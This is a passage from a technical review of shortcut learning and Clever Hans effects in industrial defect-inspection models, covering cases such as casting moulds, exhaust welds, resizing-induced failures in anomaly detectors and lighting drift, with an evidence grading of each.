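The concept's importance is the share of defective images for which S(x) is positive, averaged over repeated samples. Random squares should give about 0.5, and a statistical test checks whether the concept's importance differs from theirs. Finally, a person looks at the squares in each group and decides what they have in common.

SPACE found seven concepts with the larger squares and eight with the smaller ones. In each run, all but one were statistically significant, with importance scores between 0.71 and 1.0. Pinholes were among the top two concepts both times, so the classifier had learned the intended feature. But it also used a yellow line at an edge of the part and letters on the back.

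A specialist who knew the parts explained that the defective ones had come from a different mould, which differed slightly in shape and in its identifying letters. Anyone who could tell the moulds apart could label every image correctly without seeing a pinhole. This case resembles the invented ink-line example, but Posada-Moreno and colleagues never say that the yellow line was ink or that an inspector drew it.

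Posada-Moreno and colleagues also ran an older method, ACE, on the same classifier. ACE cuts images along boundaries of colour and brightness, pads the pieces with grey and enlarges them to full size. An enlarged pinhole looks like a large hole to a classifier that has only seen parts from a fixed distance. None of ACE's concepts specifically showed pinholes. It returned large pieces of the part, some with the yellow lines, along with scraps of metal and background, and gave most of its concepts low scores. An engineer who had used only ACE might have concluded that the classifier relied on the yellow lines alone, an impression that Posada-Moreno and colleagues call erroneous.

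The two methods point to different faults. A classifier that used only the yellow lines would be like the network that read only the phone, and would be useless once the link with the mould broke. A classifier that combines pinholes with signs of the mould might still catch most defects, depending on how much weight it gives to each. The importance scores don't measure that weight. A score of 1.0 means that a step towards the concept raises the "defective" score for every defective image, but the rise could be large or tiny.

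Testing the classifier on photographs of pinholed parts from the "good" mould and sound parts from the other one would have settled whether it relied on the mould rather than the pinholes. Posada-Moreno and colleagues report no such test. They write that finding the problem made it possible to mitigate it "with further actions", but give no result for a corrected model. They also warn that hidden biases of this kind lead to poor performance on unseen data, a reasonable prediction that they didn't measure. The study is good evidence that the classifier responded to the mould, but it doesn't document any parts being misclassified.

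One mould may really have produced more pinholes than the other, in which case knowing the mould would give some information about a casting's quality. *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (2026) similarly suggests that some chip layouts on silicon wafers may be more prone to certain defects. But inspection is supposed to judge the individual part, and a classifier that relied heavily on the mould would reject sound castings from the worse mould and could pass pinholed castings from the better one.

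SPACE doesn't find a suspicious concept in every classifier. It found only cracks in one that detected cracks in concrete with 99.9% test accuracy, although those images contain little else. In a classifier of metal nuts with 100% test accuracy, it found the coloured marks that defined the class, along with some dark metallic regions that the researchers say "could indicate a bias". *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) applied a different method to a classifier of solar installations. The three most important concepts were missing panels, broken panels and foreign objects, which were what the labels described, and every other concept scored below 0.04. Since methods of this type can find little that is suspicious in a classifier, the yellow lines and letters are harder to dismiss as an artefact of the method.

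### Exhaust welds and the wrong region

The car-parts supplier Faurecia makes exhaust systems with many welds. A leak test checks all but four of them, and those four rely on visual inspection. In *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry*, El Houd, El Hachem and Painvin (2021) set out to improve a classifier that the company had already developed for these four welds. The client wanted an accuracy of at least 97%.

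El Houd and colleagues show a heatmap for a defective weld that the classifier had labelled as good. The highlighted area lies away from the region the classifier should have judged, which they say clearly explains the mistake. They warn that a model can reach its accuracy target while relying on "a biased part of the image".

The warning is sound, but one heatmap is weak evidence for it. El Houd and colleagues computed their heatmaps for the class that the classifier had chosen, in this case "good". If a classifier misses a defect for any reason, such as poor contrast or too few similar training examples, the features that led it to choose "good" may well be elsewhere in the image. Even an accurate heatmap that highlights the wrong region is therefore close to what one would expect from an ordinary miss. The paper also doesn't name a shortcut cue.

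A short Japanese report has the same limitation. Watanabe, Matsubara and Uchino (2023), in *A study on artificial intelligence for labor savings or efficiency improvements*, applied Grad-CAM to a defect classifier at a public research institute in Gifu, using images from the company Maeda Seiko. In their examples of correct verdicts, the heatmap covered the defect. In some of the errors, it highlighted pixels outside the defect. In others, the highlighted area was fragmented and the defect contributed too little. They don't identify a cue or count how often each pattern occurred.

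At Faurecia, the remedy was to turn the heatmap into a number and use it as extra evidence. The software sorts the heatmap's pixels by colour, with red marking the most important areas, and calculates

Red Color Ratio = (number of red pixels / total number of pixels) × 100

El Houd and colleagues noticed that this ratio correlated strongly with the classifier's scores. They explain that a defect usually occupies a small part of the image, whereas the evidence for a good weld is more spread out. They then trained a second classifier on three inputs: the network's score for "good", its score for "defective" and the ratio. Of the four kinds they tried, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had a slight advantage:

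| Weld | Network alone | Network plus XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 96.5% | 98.1% |

All four welds now met the target. The abstract says the method raises accuracy "by at least 18%", but that holds only for welds 2 and 3. The other two gained less than two percentage points.

The gain doesn't show that the classifier stopped relying on the wrong region. The Red Color Ratio measures how much of the heatmap is red and ignores where the red is. A heatmap that is one-tenth red has a ratio of about 10 whether the red lies on the weld or in a corner of the background. The remedy also leaves the network unchanged, so the second classifier works with scores that are still based on whatever the network used before.

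Some of the improvement may not come from the heatmaps. The original system chose the class with the higher score, but a second classifier can learn a better cut-off from the same two scores. The cut-off can matter a great deal when the classes are unequally represented, as El Houd and colleagues say they were in their data. They don't report the obvious comparison, a second classifier trained on the two scores without the ratio.

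It is also unclear how they divided the data for the second classifier. If they tested it on its own training images, the accuracies would mean little. They let one alternative, a single decision tree, grow until it had sorted its training data almost completely, so it should have scored close to 100% on those images. It scored between 97.2% and 98.4%, which suggests that they did hold some images back. Even a proper held-out test would not rule out a shortcut. They could have checked for one more directly by producing new heatmaps for the welds that the system now classified correctly, or by changing the background of an image and leaving the weld alone, but the paper reports neither check.

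### Steel plates from a second batch

*A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection* (Mezher and Marble, 2023) reports a sharper failure in an experiment with 200 nearly identical metal mending plates. Mezher and Marble filed a small crescent out of half of the plates to imitate a manufacturing defect. They prepared and photographed 160 plates as one batch for training and validation, and bought, filed and photographed the other 40 on a separate occasion. The two batches look the same to the eye.

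A ResNet-50 classifier trained on the first batch had an AUROC of 0.995 on validation images from that batch and 0.354 on the second, where good plates tended to get higher defect scores than filed ones. The safe reading is that it had learned nothing that carried over to the second batch. The sample is too small to conclude that a cue had reversed direction. If half of the 40 plates were defective, a classifier that guessed at random would score at least this far from 0.5 about one time in nine.

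Mezher and Marble also built a more varied dataset from 132 kinds of flat metal part, buying two copies of each and filing one. Every kind of part therefore appeared in both classes, so a part's shape did not predict its label. The same type of classifier, trained on these parts, scored 0.925 on validation images and 0.923 on a later batch. It also scored 0.911 on the second batch of mending plates, although it had never seen a mending plate in training. This was far better than the classifier trained on mending plates, so the second batch was not too difficult to classify.

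Mezher and Marble also trained an object detector, a model that has to draw a box around each defect it reports. Trained on the first batch of plates, it scored 0.99 on both batches. They suggest that having to locate the defect forces a model to learn what it looks like. That is plausible, and using a detector would be an easy precaution, but the detector also differed from the classifier in other ways, including its architecture and the images used to pre-train it.

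Mezher and Marble attribute the classifier's failure to "spurious features" in the first batch but didn't identify them. The classifier can't have failed because it memorised images, since the validation plates were also new to it. The filed and unfiled plates may have differed in some way during the first photo session, for example if all the filed plates were photographed together, but they don't describe the order of the photographs. The results fit a shortcut very well, but nobody can test that explanation by separating the cue from the defect without knowing what the cue was.

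### When the labels are wrong

A classifier can also learn something unwanted without taking a shortcut. *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, describes a project to inspect vials of freeze-dried drugs. The manufacturer's existing system followed fixed rules and rejected too many good vials. The team trained a network on 2,500 images that people had checked and another 17,300 labeled by the existing system, and the network also learned to reject too many good vials.

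In a test on 37 images of good vials that the old system had wrongly rejected, an early version recognised only 8 as good. After the team added more varied training images, a new version recognised 24. The article attributes the poor first result mainly to a lack of difficult examples in the training data, so the wrong labels were only part of the problem.

To the extent that the labels were at fault, the vial case is the inspection counterpart of a wrongly specified reward, since the network reproduced the errors in its labels. The network that sorted bottles by which phone had photographed them was given correct labels but learned a different rule that also fitted them. Both networks would do well on a held-out test with labels from the same source, but correcting the labels would help only with the vials.

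### Grading the evidence

Each case's grade reflects how close it is to a working factory. The strongest evidence of practical harm would be a failure that someone observed in production and traced to a shortcut. A fault that engineers found during an industrial project ranks second, followed by a change that researchers simulated, usually on a public dataset, and then an anecdote. The table lists separately how well the researchers established the cause.

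| Case | Grade | Known cue | Test with cue and intended feature separated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shampoo bottles, original project | Fault found in an industrial project | Camera | None reported |
| Shampoo bottles, later dataset | Simulated change | Camera | Yes |
| Castings | Fault found in an industrial project | Mould | None reported |
| Exhaust welds | Fault found in an industrial project | None | None reported |
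| Gifu defect images | Fault found in an industrial project | None | None reported |
| Mending plates | Simulated change | None | No, only a new batch |

The later bottle dataset and the mending plates only loosely match the grade they were given, because the researchers made their own images instead of altering a public dataset. The bottles are the only case with strong evidence on both counts, and only because the same team encountered the fault in a real project and then reproduced it.

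The lowest grade includes practitioners' warnings that aren't backed by measurements. *Surface Defect Classification in Real-Time Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes how a team inspecting sheet materials deleted images of empty material edges and images that were entirely black or white. The paper says that models would otherwise "learn wrong features", but it doesn't report training a model on the uncleaned images to test this.

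No case has the highest grade. There appears to be no published account of a production failure traced to a confirmed shortcut in a supervised inspection model. The exhaust weld comes closest because the classifier did pass a bad part, but El Houd and colleagues don't say this happened on a live production line, and nobody confirmed the shortcut. There also seem to be no well-documented cases for several plausible factory cues, including the fixture that holds the part, inspectors' pen marks and the lettering on X-ray images of welds.

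This lack of reports is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Manufacturers have little to gain from publishing the defects they missed, and even the casting study left out pictures of the lettering for confidentiality. A missed defect may also surface only months later, as a warranty claim, when nobody is likely to check what in the image the classifier relied on. The published cases come mostly from people who already suspected a problem or were testing a tool designed to find one.

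## Anomaly detectors that are right for the wrong reason

The bottle and casting classifiers trained on two labelled groups of images that differed in more than the intended feature. An anomaly detector that trains only on good parts can't learn that defects go with a certain camera or mould, because its training images contain none. But it gets no information about which differences matter, so any departure from those images can raise the score, whether it is a crack, the grain of a plank or a speck on the table. A defective part may therefore get a high score that comes largely from pixels outside the defect.

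### How the score adds up

The simplest detectors compare a new image with every good one, pixel by pixel. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built one that they call D2Neighbors. Its score is

o(x) = −(1/γ) log [ (1/N) Σ_j exp(−γ ‖x − u_j‖²) ]

Here x is the new image, u_1 to u_N are the training images, and ‖x − u_j‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences between x and u_j. The exponential gives most of the weight to the smallest distances, so the score is roughly the distance to the most similar good images. With a larger γ, the score depends on fewer of these images.

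An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so tiny differences can add up to more than a defect does. Suppose a detector scores each new image by its squared distance from a stored image of a good part. In this invented example, random grain in each of the two images adds 100 to the score, and a defect adds 50. Good parts score 200 and defective parts score 250, so a threshold of 225 separates them perfectly, even though four-fifths of a defective part's score comes from grain. If software then smooths the new images, only the grain in the stored images remains. Good parts now score 100 and defective parts score 150, so every part passes, including the defective ones.

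PatchCore works differently. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, start from a network pre-trained on everyday photographs and use its middle layers to describe each small patch of an image as a list of numbers, z_p. With M for the memory bank of good patches, the basic score is

s* = max_p min_{m ∈ M} ‖z_p − m‖

For every patch, the software finds the most similar stored patch, and the patch with the worst match sets the score for the whole image. A final weighting raises the score if the matching stored patch is itself unusual. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports 784 patches per image and about 200,000 stored vectors for a typical product with 200 to 300 training images. PatchCore keeps only a subset that still covers the variety of the full set. Roth and colleagues found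 that keeping only 1% of the patches barely changed the results.

PatchCore scores an image by its worst-matching patch instead of summing over all patches, so grain spread over the whole image can't add up in the score. But the worst-matching patch might not contain the defect, and the network that describes the patches may respond strongly to irrelevant details.

### Three detectors and a Clever Hans score

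*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic search for this fault. It used MVTec AD, which covers 15 kinds of product and material and is the easier predecessor of MVTec AD 2. The test images in MVTec AD come with outlines of the true defects, so the researchers could compare these with what a detector responded to.

They trained three types of detector on each product. A kernel density estimator has the same formula as D2Neighbors, apart from a constant. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it as r(x), and its score is the squared error ‖r(x) − x‖². A deep one-class model passes the image through a pre-trained network and measures how far the resulting features φ(x) lie from a fixed centre, ‖φ(x)‖². (This last type had some help from defective images, which the researchers used to tune one setting.)

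To produce the heatmaps, they worked backwards from the score and divided it among the inputs of each layer until they reached the pixels. They then computed, for each detector and product,

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUROC. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap h, with negative values set to zero, and the true defect mask m, which is 1 inside the defect and 0 elsewhere:

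(h · m) / (‖h‖ ‖m‖)

It is 1 if the heatmap covers the defect evenly and marks nothing else, and 0 if the two don't overlap. On a scale of 100, the deep one-class model detected defective toothbrushes with an AUROC of 96.4 and had a Clever Hans score of 76.0. The agreement between its heatmaps and the defects was therefore only 96.4 − 76.0 = 20.4. The same subtraction gives the last column for the three highest scores of each type:

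| Detector | Product | Detection | Clever Hans score | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Kernel density | Grid | 71.7 | 61.4 | 10.3 |
| Kernel density | Zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Autoencoder | Wood | 88.5 | 64.8 | 23.7 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
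| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |

The Clever Hans score is a rough measure, because a detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50 and will also score 50 if its heatmaps never touch the defect. The kernel density estimator's score for zippers is not far from that, and the detector is mostly wrong there. The interesting rows are those with high detection, such as toothbrush, bottle and wood.

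Agreement can also be low when a heatmap marks only defective pixels. If a heatmap evenly marks a fraction f of the defect and nothing else, the cosine similarity is √f. A heatmap that marked 4% of a toothbrush's defect in this way would score 0.20, about the same as the actual toothbrush heatmap. A detector that responded only to the edge of a large defect would therefore score low, though few engineers would object to it.

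For some products, the example images are stronger evidence than the score. One bottle, seen from above, had a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's heatmap marked fine details on the outer part. On a zipper that had come open, the deep model's heatmap mostly marked the border between the fabric and the white background. On wood with small holes, the kernel density estimator's heatmap mostly marked the stripes of the grain.

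Kauffmann and colleagues propose a separate cause for each detector type. For the kernel density estimator they give a derivation. When images have very many pixels, the distances between different pairs of images become nearly equal. The exponentials in the score are then almost linear, and the soft minimum turns into a plain average:

o(x) ≈ (1/N) Σ_j ‖x − x_j‖² + constant = ‖x − x̄‖² + another constant

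where x_j are the training images and x̄ is their mean. The detector ends up comparing each plank with the average plank. Since the average of many planks has hardly any stripes, every real plank departs from it wherever it has one.

An autoencoder fails when the image it rebuilds is far from any real image of a good part. The error then reflects how hard each region is to rebuild, and a smooth blob of contamination can be easier to rebuild than the fine pattern at a bottle's rim. The deep one-class model uses a pre-trained network that compresses the image and discards some of the directions in which a part could be abnormal, so a defect may have only a weak effect on the score. For both models, the researchers argue from the model's structure and a few examples, without a derivation.

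They also averaged the three detectors' scores after putting them on a common scale. The combination had a lower average AUROC than the deep model alone, but also a lower Clever Hans score, so they expected it to generalise better. However, they tested all the detectors only on ordinary MVTec images, so their prediction that a high Clever Hans score leads to failures in use remained untested.

### A change of resizing software

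Several of the same researchers tested such a prediction in the D2Neighbors study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025). The figures below are from the 2024 preprint. The published abstract also reports a significant loss of performance under plausible changes in the data, but gives no numbers.

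D2Neighbors is a crude detector, but it reached F1 scores of about 0.9 or more on five of the 15 MVTec products: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Kauffmann and colleagues kept only these five, to find out how it did so well.

An ordinary heatmap divides the score among pixels. They also divided it among spatial frequencies, from broad variations in brightness to the finest texture. The method relies on a set of wave patterns v_k, the same kind that JPEG compression uses. Any image is a sum of these patterns, so the squared distance splits exactly into one term per pattern:

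‖x − u_j‖² = Σ_k [v_k · (x − u_j)]²

The software first shares the score among the training images, with the nearest getting the largest shares R_j. It then divides each share among the patterns in proportion to these terms:

R_k = Σ_j R_j [v_k · (x − u_j)]² / ‖x − u_j‖²

Rewriting the distance this way doesn't change any score. A version of the calculation that tracks pixels as well as patterns shows where in the image each frequency contributes.

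Unlike in the worst cases from 2020, most of D2Neighbors' score came from pixels inside the actual defect. But a "non-negligible part" came from the background, mainly from fine detail, which corresponds to high frequencies. At those frequencies, the detector responded to the bottle's border, the text on the capsule, specks on the pill, wood stripes and individual toothbrush bristles, none of which usually indicates a defect. The defects showed up mostly at middle frequencies.

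If much of the anomaly score comes from fine detail, removing that detail should impair detection. The researchers had shrunk the original photographs to 224 by 224 pixels by nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one original pixel for each new one and discards the rest, so much of the grain survives. For the test images only, they then switched to a method that blends neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother picture. This method is the default in the software library torchvision, and most people would say it produces better images.

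With the smoother images, D2Neighbors' average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and its miss rate rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The team also tried versions of D2Neighbors that raise each pixel difference to the first or fourth power instead of squaring it:

| Detector | F1, coarse resizing | F1, smooth resizing | F1 with blur, coarse | F1 with blur, smooth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
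| D2Neighbors, squared | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, first power | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth power | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The differences in how much each D2Neighbors version's performance fell support the explanation. The version that uses the first power gives small differences the most weight relative to large ones, so grain affects it most, and its performance fell the most. Its F1 dropped from 0.91 to 0.45 on capsules, which lie on a rough surface that fills much of the image with fine noise. The standard version did worst on wood, where fine texture also fills the image, and its F1 dropped from 0.93 to 0.67.

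PatchCore's average conceals a large drop on one product. Its score on toothbrushes fell from 0.89 to 0.64, while no other product lost more than 0.04. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that its network reacts strongly to the pattern of the bristles, and that smoothing makes the thin, bent bristles of a defective brush too faint to register. This mechanism would differ from the one in D2Neighbors because the smoothing weakens the defect itself.

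The researchers attribute D2Neighbors' extra misses to a fall in the score of every image, which causes misses only if the threshold stays the same. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 225 to 125 would separate the parts perfectly again. F1 and the miss rate can worsen either because the threshold is now too high or because the scores no longer separate good parts from bad ones. Comparing the AUROC before and after the change could show which happened. A plant may therefore be able to repair part of the damage by recalibrating on a few dozen new images of good parts, if someone notices that recalibration is needed.

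Nobody observed this failure in a factory. The second condition, labelled "deployed", consists of the same public test photographs resized by a different program, so this report grades it as a simulated change on a public dataset. The change is realistic, since an engineer might replace an image-processing library without retesting the detector. However, the images in the first condition were unusually grainy. The preprint attributes mainly to the resizing method the gap between its PatchCore results and those of Roth and colleagues, who misclassified only 42 of 1,725 MVTec test images at the best threshold.

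More noise can also make a detector malfunction, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, in which BIFOLD, the team's Berlin institute, summarizes the published study. This is less surprising than better image quality causing a detector to miss defects.

To correct this, the researchers put a Gaussian filter 11 pixels wide in front of each detector and rebuilt the detectors so that the stored images were blurred too. This largely restored performance, raising F1 on the smooth images to between 0.92 and 0.96. For the first-power version, the results on coarse and smooth images became identical to two decimal places on all five products. But this was an easy test, because blurring removes most of the difference between the two resizing methods. We can't infer from it how well the blurred detectors would work with a new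 lamp or a shifted camera, and on a product with hairline cracks the same filter could erase the defects.

### Whether the heatmap can be trusted

The Clever Hans score relies on the heatmap correctly showing which parts of the image the detector used. If the heatmap is wrong, it can have low agreement with the defect even when the detector is fine.

*Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose verdicts depended on the defect even though its attention map did not locate it. Clef-flash, which answers yes-or-no questions about images, detected defects on MVTec AD with an AUROC of 0.924 without being adapted to the products. Lee extracted an attention map from the part of the model that makes the decision and compared it with the true defects. The pixel-level AUROC was 0.391, worse than chance. But when Lee replaced the defect with matching blocks from an image of a good part,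 the model reversed 76.2% of its correct detections. Replacing the same number of random blocks elsewhere reversed 3.4%. Subtracting the map's agreement from the detection accuracy would therefore have made Clef-flash look like a Clever Hans when it was not. Lee also found that hiding the image from this attention mechanism left detection unchanged, so the map had little to do with the decision.

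This result doesn't apply directly to the heatmaps in the two Clever Hans studies, because attention maps are easier to compute and less closely linked to the output. How far those heatmaps can be trusted depends on the detector. In D2Neighbors, the distance is a sum over pixels or frequencies, so the explanation mostly lists the terms. The resizing experiment then confirmed by intervention that fine detail affected the verdicts. For the deep one-class model, the researchers passed the score back through many layers and treated several changing quantities as constant. They never altered the toothbrush images to check the result. The figure of 76.0 is therefore much weaker evidence of a fault than the rise in D2Neighbors' miss rate, even though it looks more dramatic.

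De Santis, Leo and Brambilla intervened on PatchCore itself in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026). For each patch, they subtracted the nearest stored description from the patch's own, r_p = z_p − m_p. The length of this difference is the patch's anomaly score. They trained a small network to break these differences into 64 recurring components per product, with at most four active in any patch. They then used a multimodal language model to label each component "anomaly", "distractor" or "uncertain" based on example patches.

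Removing the distractors and rescoring the patches raised the average AUROC over 40 product categories from 0.872 to 0.881. Also amplifying the anomaly components raised it to 0.886, while removing random components made no difference. Irrelevant variation therefore contributes to PatchCore's errors, but removing the variation that the language model could identify fixed only a small part of those errors. The method also needs some defective images, typically about ten per product, which a detector trained only on good parts would not have.

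### Whether "shortcut" is the right word

A shortcut needs a cue that predicts the label, and grain doesn't seem to predict it, since good and defective parts both have it. The blur gives some evidence of this, because removing fine detail raised F1 for three of the four detectors and lowered it by 0.01 for the other. If the detectors had relied on fine detail for their good results on the original images, removing it should have made those results worse. Fine detail was inflating the anomaly scores without helping to separate good parts from defective ones.

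Both Clever Hans studies attribute the failure mainly to the detectors rather than the data. Supervised networks can learn to ignore irrelevant frequencies because training on labels penalises them for using the wrong ones. A detector that measures distance to stored images has no such mechanism. In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues compared this with the horse, which could not have learned arithmetic from any number of worked examples and would have kept watching people instead. The comparison is not quite exact, because Hans's cue, the questioner's movements, did predict the right answer, whereas grain doesn't predict defects. The failure of D2Neighbors is better described as a structural fault than as a shortcut, although a held-out test with the usual images fails to expose either.

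The 2024 preprint also describes a clear shortcut in an experiment unrelated to inspection. The team used features from CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and captions from the internet, to sort photographs of trucks into eight classes. Many pictures of garbage trucks had a text logo in the corner, so here the cue did predict the label. When the researchers added a similar logo to every test image, accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 80.5%, and more than half of the errors were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. Removing the ten internal features that responded most to text brought accuracy back to 85.0%.

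An anomaly detector can learn a shortcut of this kind if it trains on examples of anomalies. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a detector with photographs of horses as the anomalies and a large collection of other pictures as the normal images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a watermark in the lower left corner. On some of these, the detector's heatmap marked the watermark and gave low scores to everything else, including the horse. The heatmap also tended to mark bars and fences, because many of the horses were jumping or standing in enclosures. Many manufacturers now add a few real or artificial defects to their training images, so their detectors can learn shortcuts in the same way.

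Even if a detector is trained only on good parts, a correlation in the test images could still mislead the people testing it. If someone photographed all the defective parts on a different day from the good ones, a slight change in the light would raise their anomaly scores, and the detector would appear to find defects that it can't detect.

The choice of word affects the remedy. Better data, such as pictures of horses without watermarks, removes a watermark shortcut, but more data may not help D2Neighbors. Suppose the plant in the invented example still uses both smooth and grainy images, and adds smooth pictures of good parts to the stored set. A smooth picture of a defective part now has a smooth neighbour, so it scores just 50 for its defect. Grainy pictures of good parts score 100 because of their grain, so any threshold that passes them also passes the defective part.

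## Changed lighting and other shifts that are not always shortcuts

D2Neighbors began to miss a quarter of defects after researchers changed only the resizing software, and factory conditions change much more than that. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) gives the example of a plant that inspects magnetic tiles, where sensors degrade, daylight varies with the season and batches of material differ.

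A loss of accuracy after a change in lighting or a similar shift can't confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, because other faults have the same effect. In *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that defect classifiers may rely on background texture or illumination and then fail with new batches or cameras. They present this as a general risk and don't measure it.

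### Three explanations and the errors they predict

Suppose a plant replaces a dim lamp with a bright one, and its inspection model gets worse.

The model may have used the light as a cue. If most photographs of good parts came from a dim production line and most photographs of defective parts from a bright workbench, the rule "bright means defective" would fit the training images. The light must have varied during training for this to happen, since constant light can't help distinguish good parts from defective ones. Such correlations occur in factories. *Cognitive Visual Inspection Service for LCD Manufacturing Industry* (2021) reports that, in images from one line and period, the kind of defect could correlate strongly with the product type, and so with the background texture.

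A model may also have learned the right feature but fail because that feature is no longer visible in the image. *Complex-Object Visual Inspection via Multiple Lighting Configurations* (2020) describes a system that photographs each object under 12 lighting settings. One defect was visible in every image except those taken with the central light at medium and high exposure. The model in *Sequential PatchCore* (2025) missed the parts of long scratches where the scratches changed from bright to dark against the surface.

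Finally, the model may treat any change as a defect, as an anomaly detector tends to do. Each explanation predicts errors in different places:

| | Good part | Defective part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dim light | No extra errors | Misses, if the light was a cue |
| Bright light | False alarms, if the light was a cue or any change counts as a defect | Misses, if the light hides the defect |

A plant can't tell from its errors under the new lamp alone whether a model relies on a lighting cue or reacts to change in general, because both lead to false alarms. Testing defective parts in dim light would distinguish the two, since a model relying on the cue would pass them. If the good parts in training had been the ones in bright light, that model would instead miss defects under the new lamp, just as if the lamp had hidden them, but it would also reject good parts in dim light.

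A real model may combine these cases. A bright lamp can also create reflections that look like scratches, which would cause false alarms even in a model that has learned to detect scratches.

As with the resized images, the AUROC among bright images stays high if the lamp only shifts every score by the same amount, and falls if the lamp hides defects. A model that responds only to the lighting would have an AUROC of about 0.5 within either lighting condition.

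### Smudged sticks and badly exposed bottles

*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Polytechnique Montréal and the company Sycodal, followed two classifiers from development into on-site testing. One checked the logo and text on popsicle sticks, and the other checked glass bottles in packaging boxes from above. Each had about 1,200 images for training and validation.

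The stick classifier's F1 fell from 93.2% in validation to 45.7% on site, and the bottle classifier's from 93.3% to 76.6%. The on-site figures cover 356 stick images and 455 bottle images from periods when the classifiers were doing badly, so they don't represent typical performance. This report grades these as failures observed in production, but nobody traced them to a shortcut.

Experts who examined the images found that a slightly damaged ink dispenser had smudged the print on the sticks. The defects in the training images were pale prints, off-centre text and missing parts of the logo, so the classifier had not been trained on smudges. At the bottle plant, the camera's exposure settings no longer suited the ambient light, and the line had begun to produce bottles with a new defect, an open mark in the body. The classifier's predictions for the new defect were almost random.

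Abbassi and colleagues don't report misses and false alarms separately, and the split can't be worked out from the F1 score. Their other figures imply about 84 errors on the 356 stick images. If the F1 score is for finding defective sticks, the model also correctly flagged about 36, since 36 / (36 + 42) is roughly 0.46, where 42 is half the number of errors. The miss rate could then be anything from zero, if all the errors were false alarms, to 70%, if they were all misses.

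The experts' comments suggest that the classifier missed faults. Most of the images it got right also had a familiar fault, such as off-centre print, so it probably passed many sticks whose only fault was a smudge. None of the three explanations fits this exactly, because a smudge is easy to see and the classifier had no examples of one.

The bottle results are harder to interpret because the lighting and the product changed together, and the paper doesn't report errors separately for bottles with and without the open mark. It also doesn't say whether good and defective bottles had the same lighting in training. The classifier is less likely than an anomaly detector to be reacting to change in general, because a classifier isn't designed to label unfamiliar images as defective.

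The team then tried to repair both classifiers without paying people to label the new images. They used each classifier's own verdicts as labels and applied two filters to remove unreliable ones:

1. **Confidence.** The software discards images on which the classifier is unsure.
2. **Similarity.** It summarises each remaining image by its colours and by the output of a network that compresses images. It then discards images that are too unlike the original training set.

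The confidence filter kept 93% of the wrong verdicts on the bottle images. The two filters together kept 59% of the stick images and 37% of the bottle images. In both cases, about 15% of the remaining labels were wrong. The abstract's figure of "less than 9%" is a share of all the production images, including those the filters removed.

| F1 on | Before retraining | Retrained on all new images | Retrained on filtered images |
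| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sticks, original validation | 93.2% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Sticks, production | 45.7% | 48.8% | 59.7% |
| Bottles, original validation | 93.3% | 80.2% | 93.8% |
| Bottles, production | 76.6% | 71.4% | 79.1% |

Filtering recovered 14 of the 47.5 points that the stick classifier had lost, but it reduced accuracy on the original images. The bottle classifier regained only 2.5 of 16.7 points. These gains may be slightly overstated because the production test included images used for retraining.

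Retraining a classifier on its own labels can't teach it that smudges are defects if it has labelled smudged sticks as good. For the same reason, retraining should not stop a classifier from relying on lighting, since one that sorts bottles by brightness would produce labels that repeat the mistake. The bottle classifier's small improvement is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't relying on lighting. According to the experts, most of the images with the new defect had been filtered out, and the improvement came from learning on bottles that differed in brightness.

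### Detectors under simulated and real drift

Baitieva and colleagues tested eight anomaly detectors on 12 products after altering every test image. Software applied one or two random changes to each, chosen from blur or noise, changes of colour or added shadows, and a slight rotation, crop or change of perspective. The team also used AeBAD-S, a set of photographs of aero-engine blades in which the background, lighting or camera angle really did change. The table gives the AUROC, out of 100, for four of the detectors:

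| Detector | 12 products, unaltered | 12 products, altered | Blades, same conditions | Blades, changed conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |

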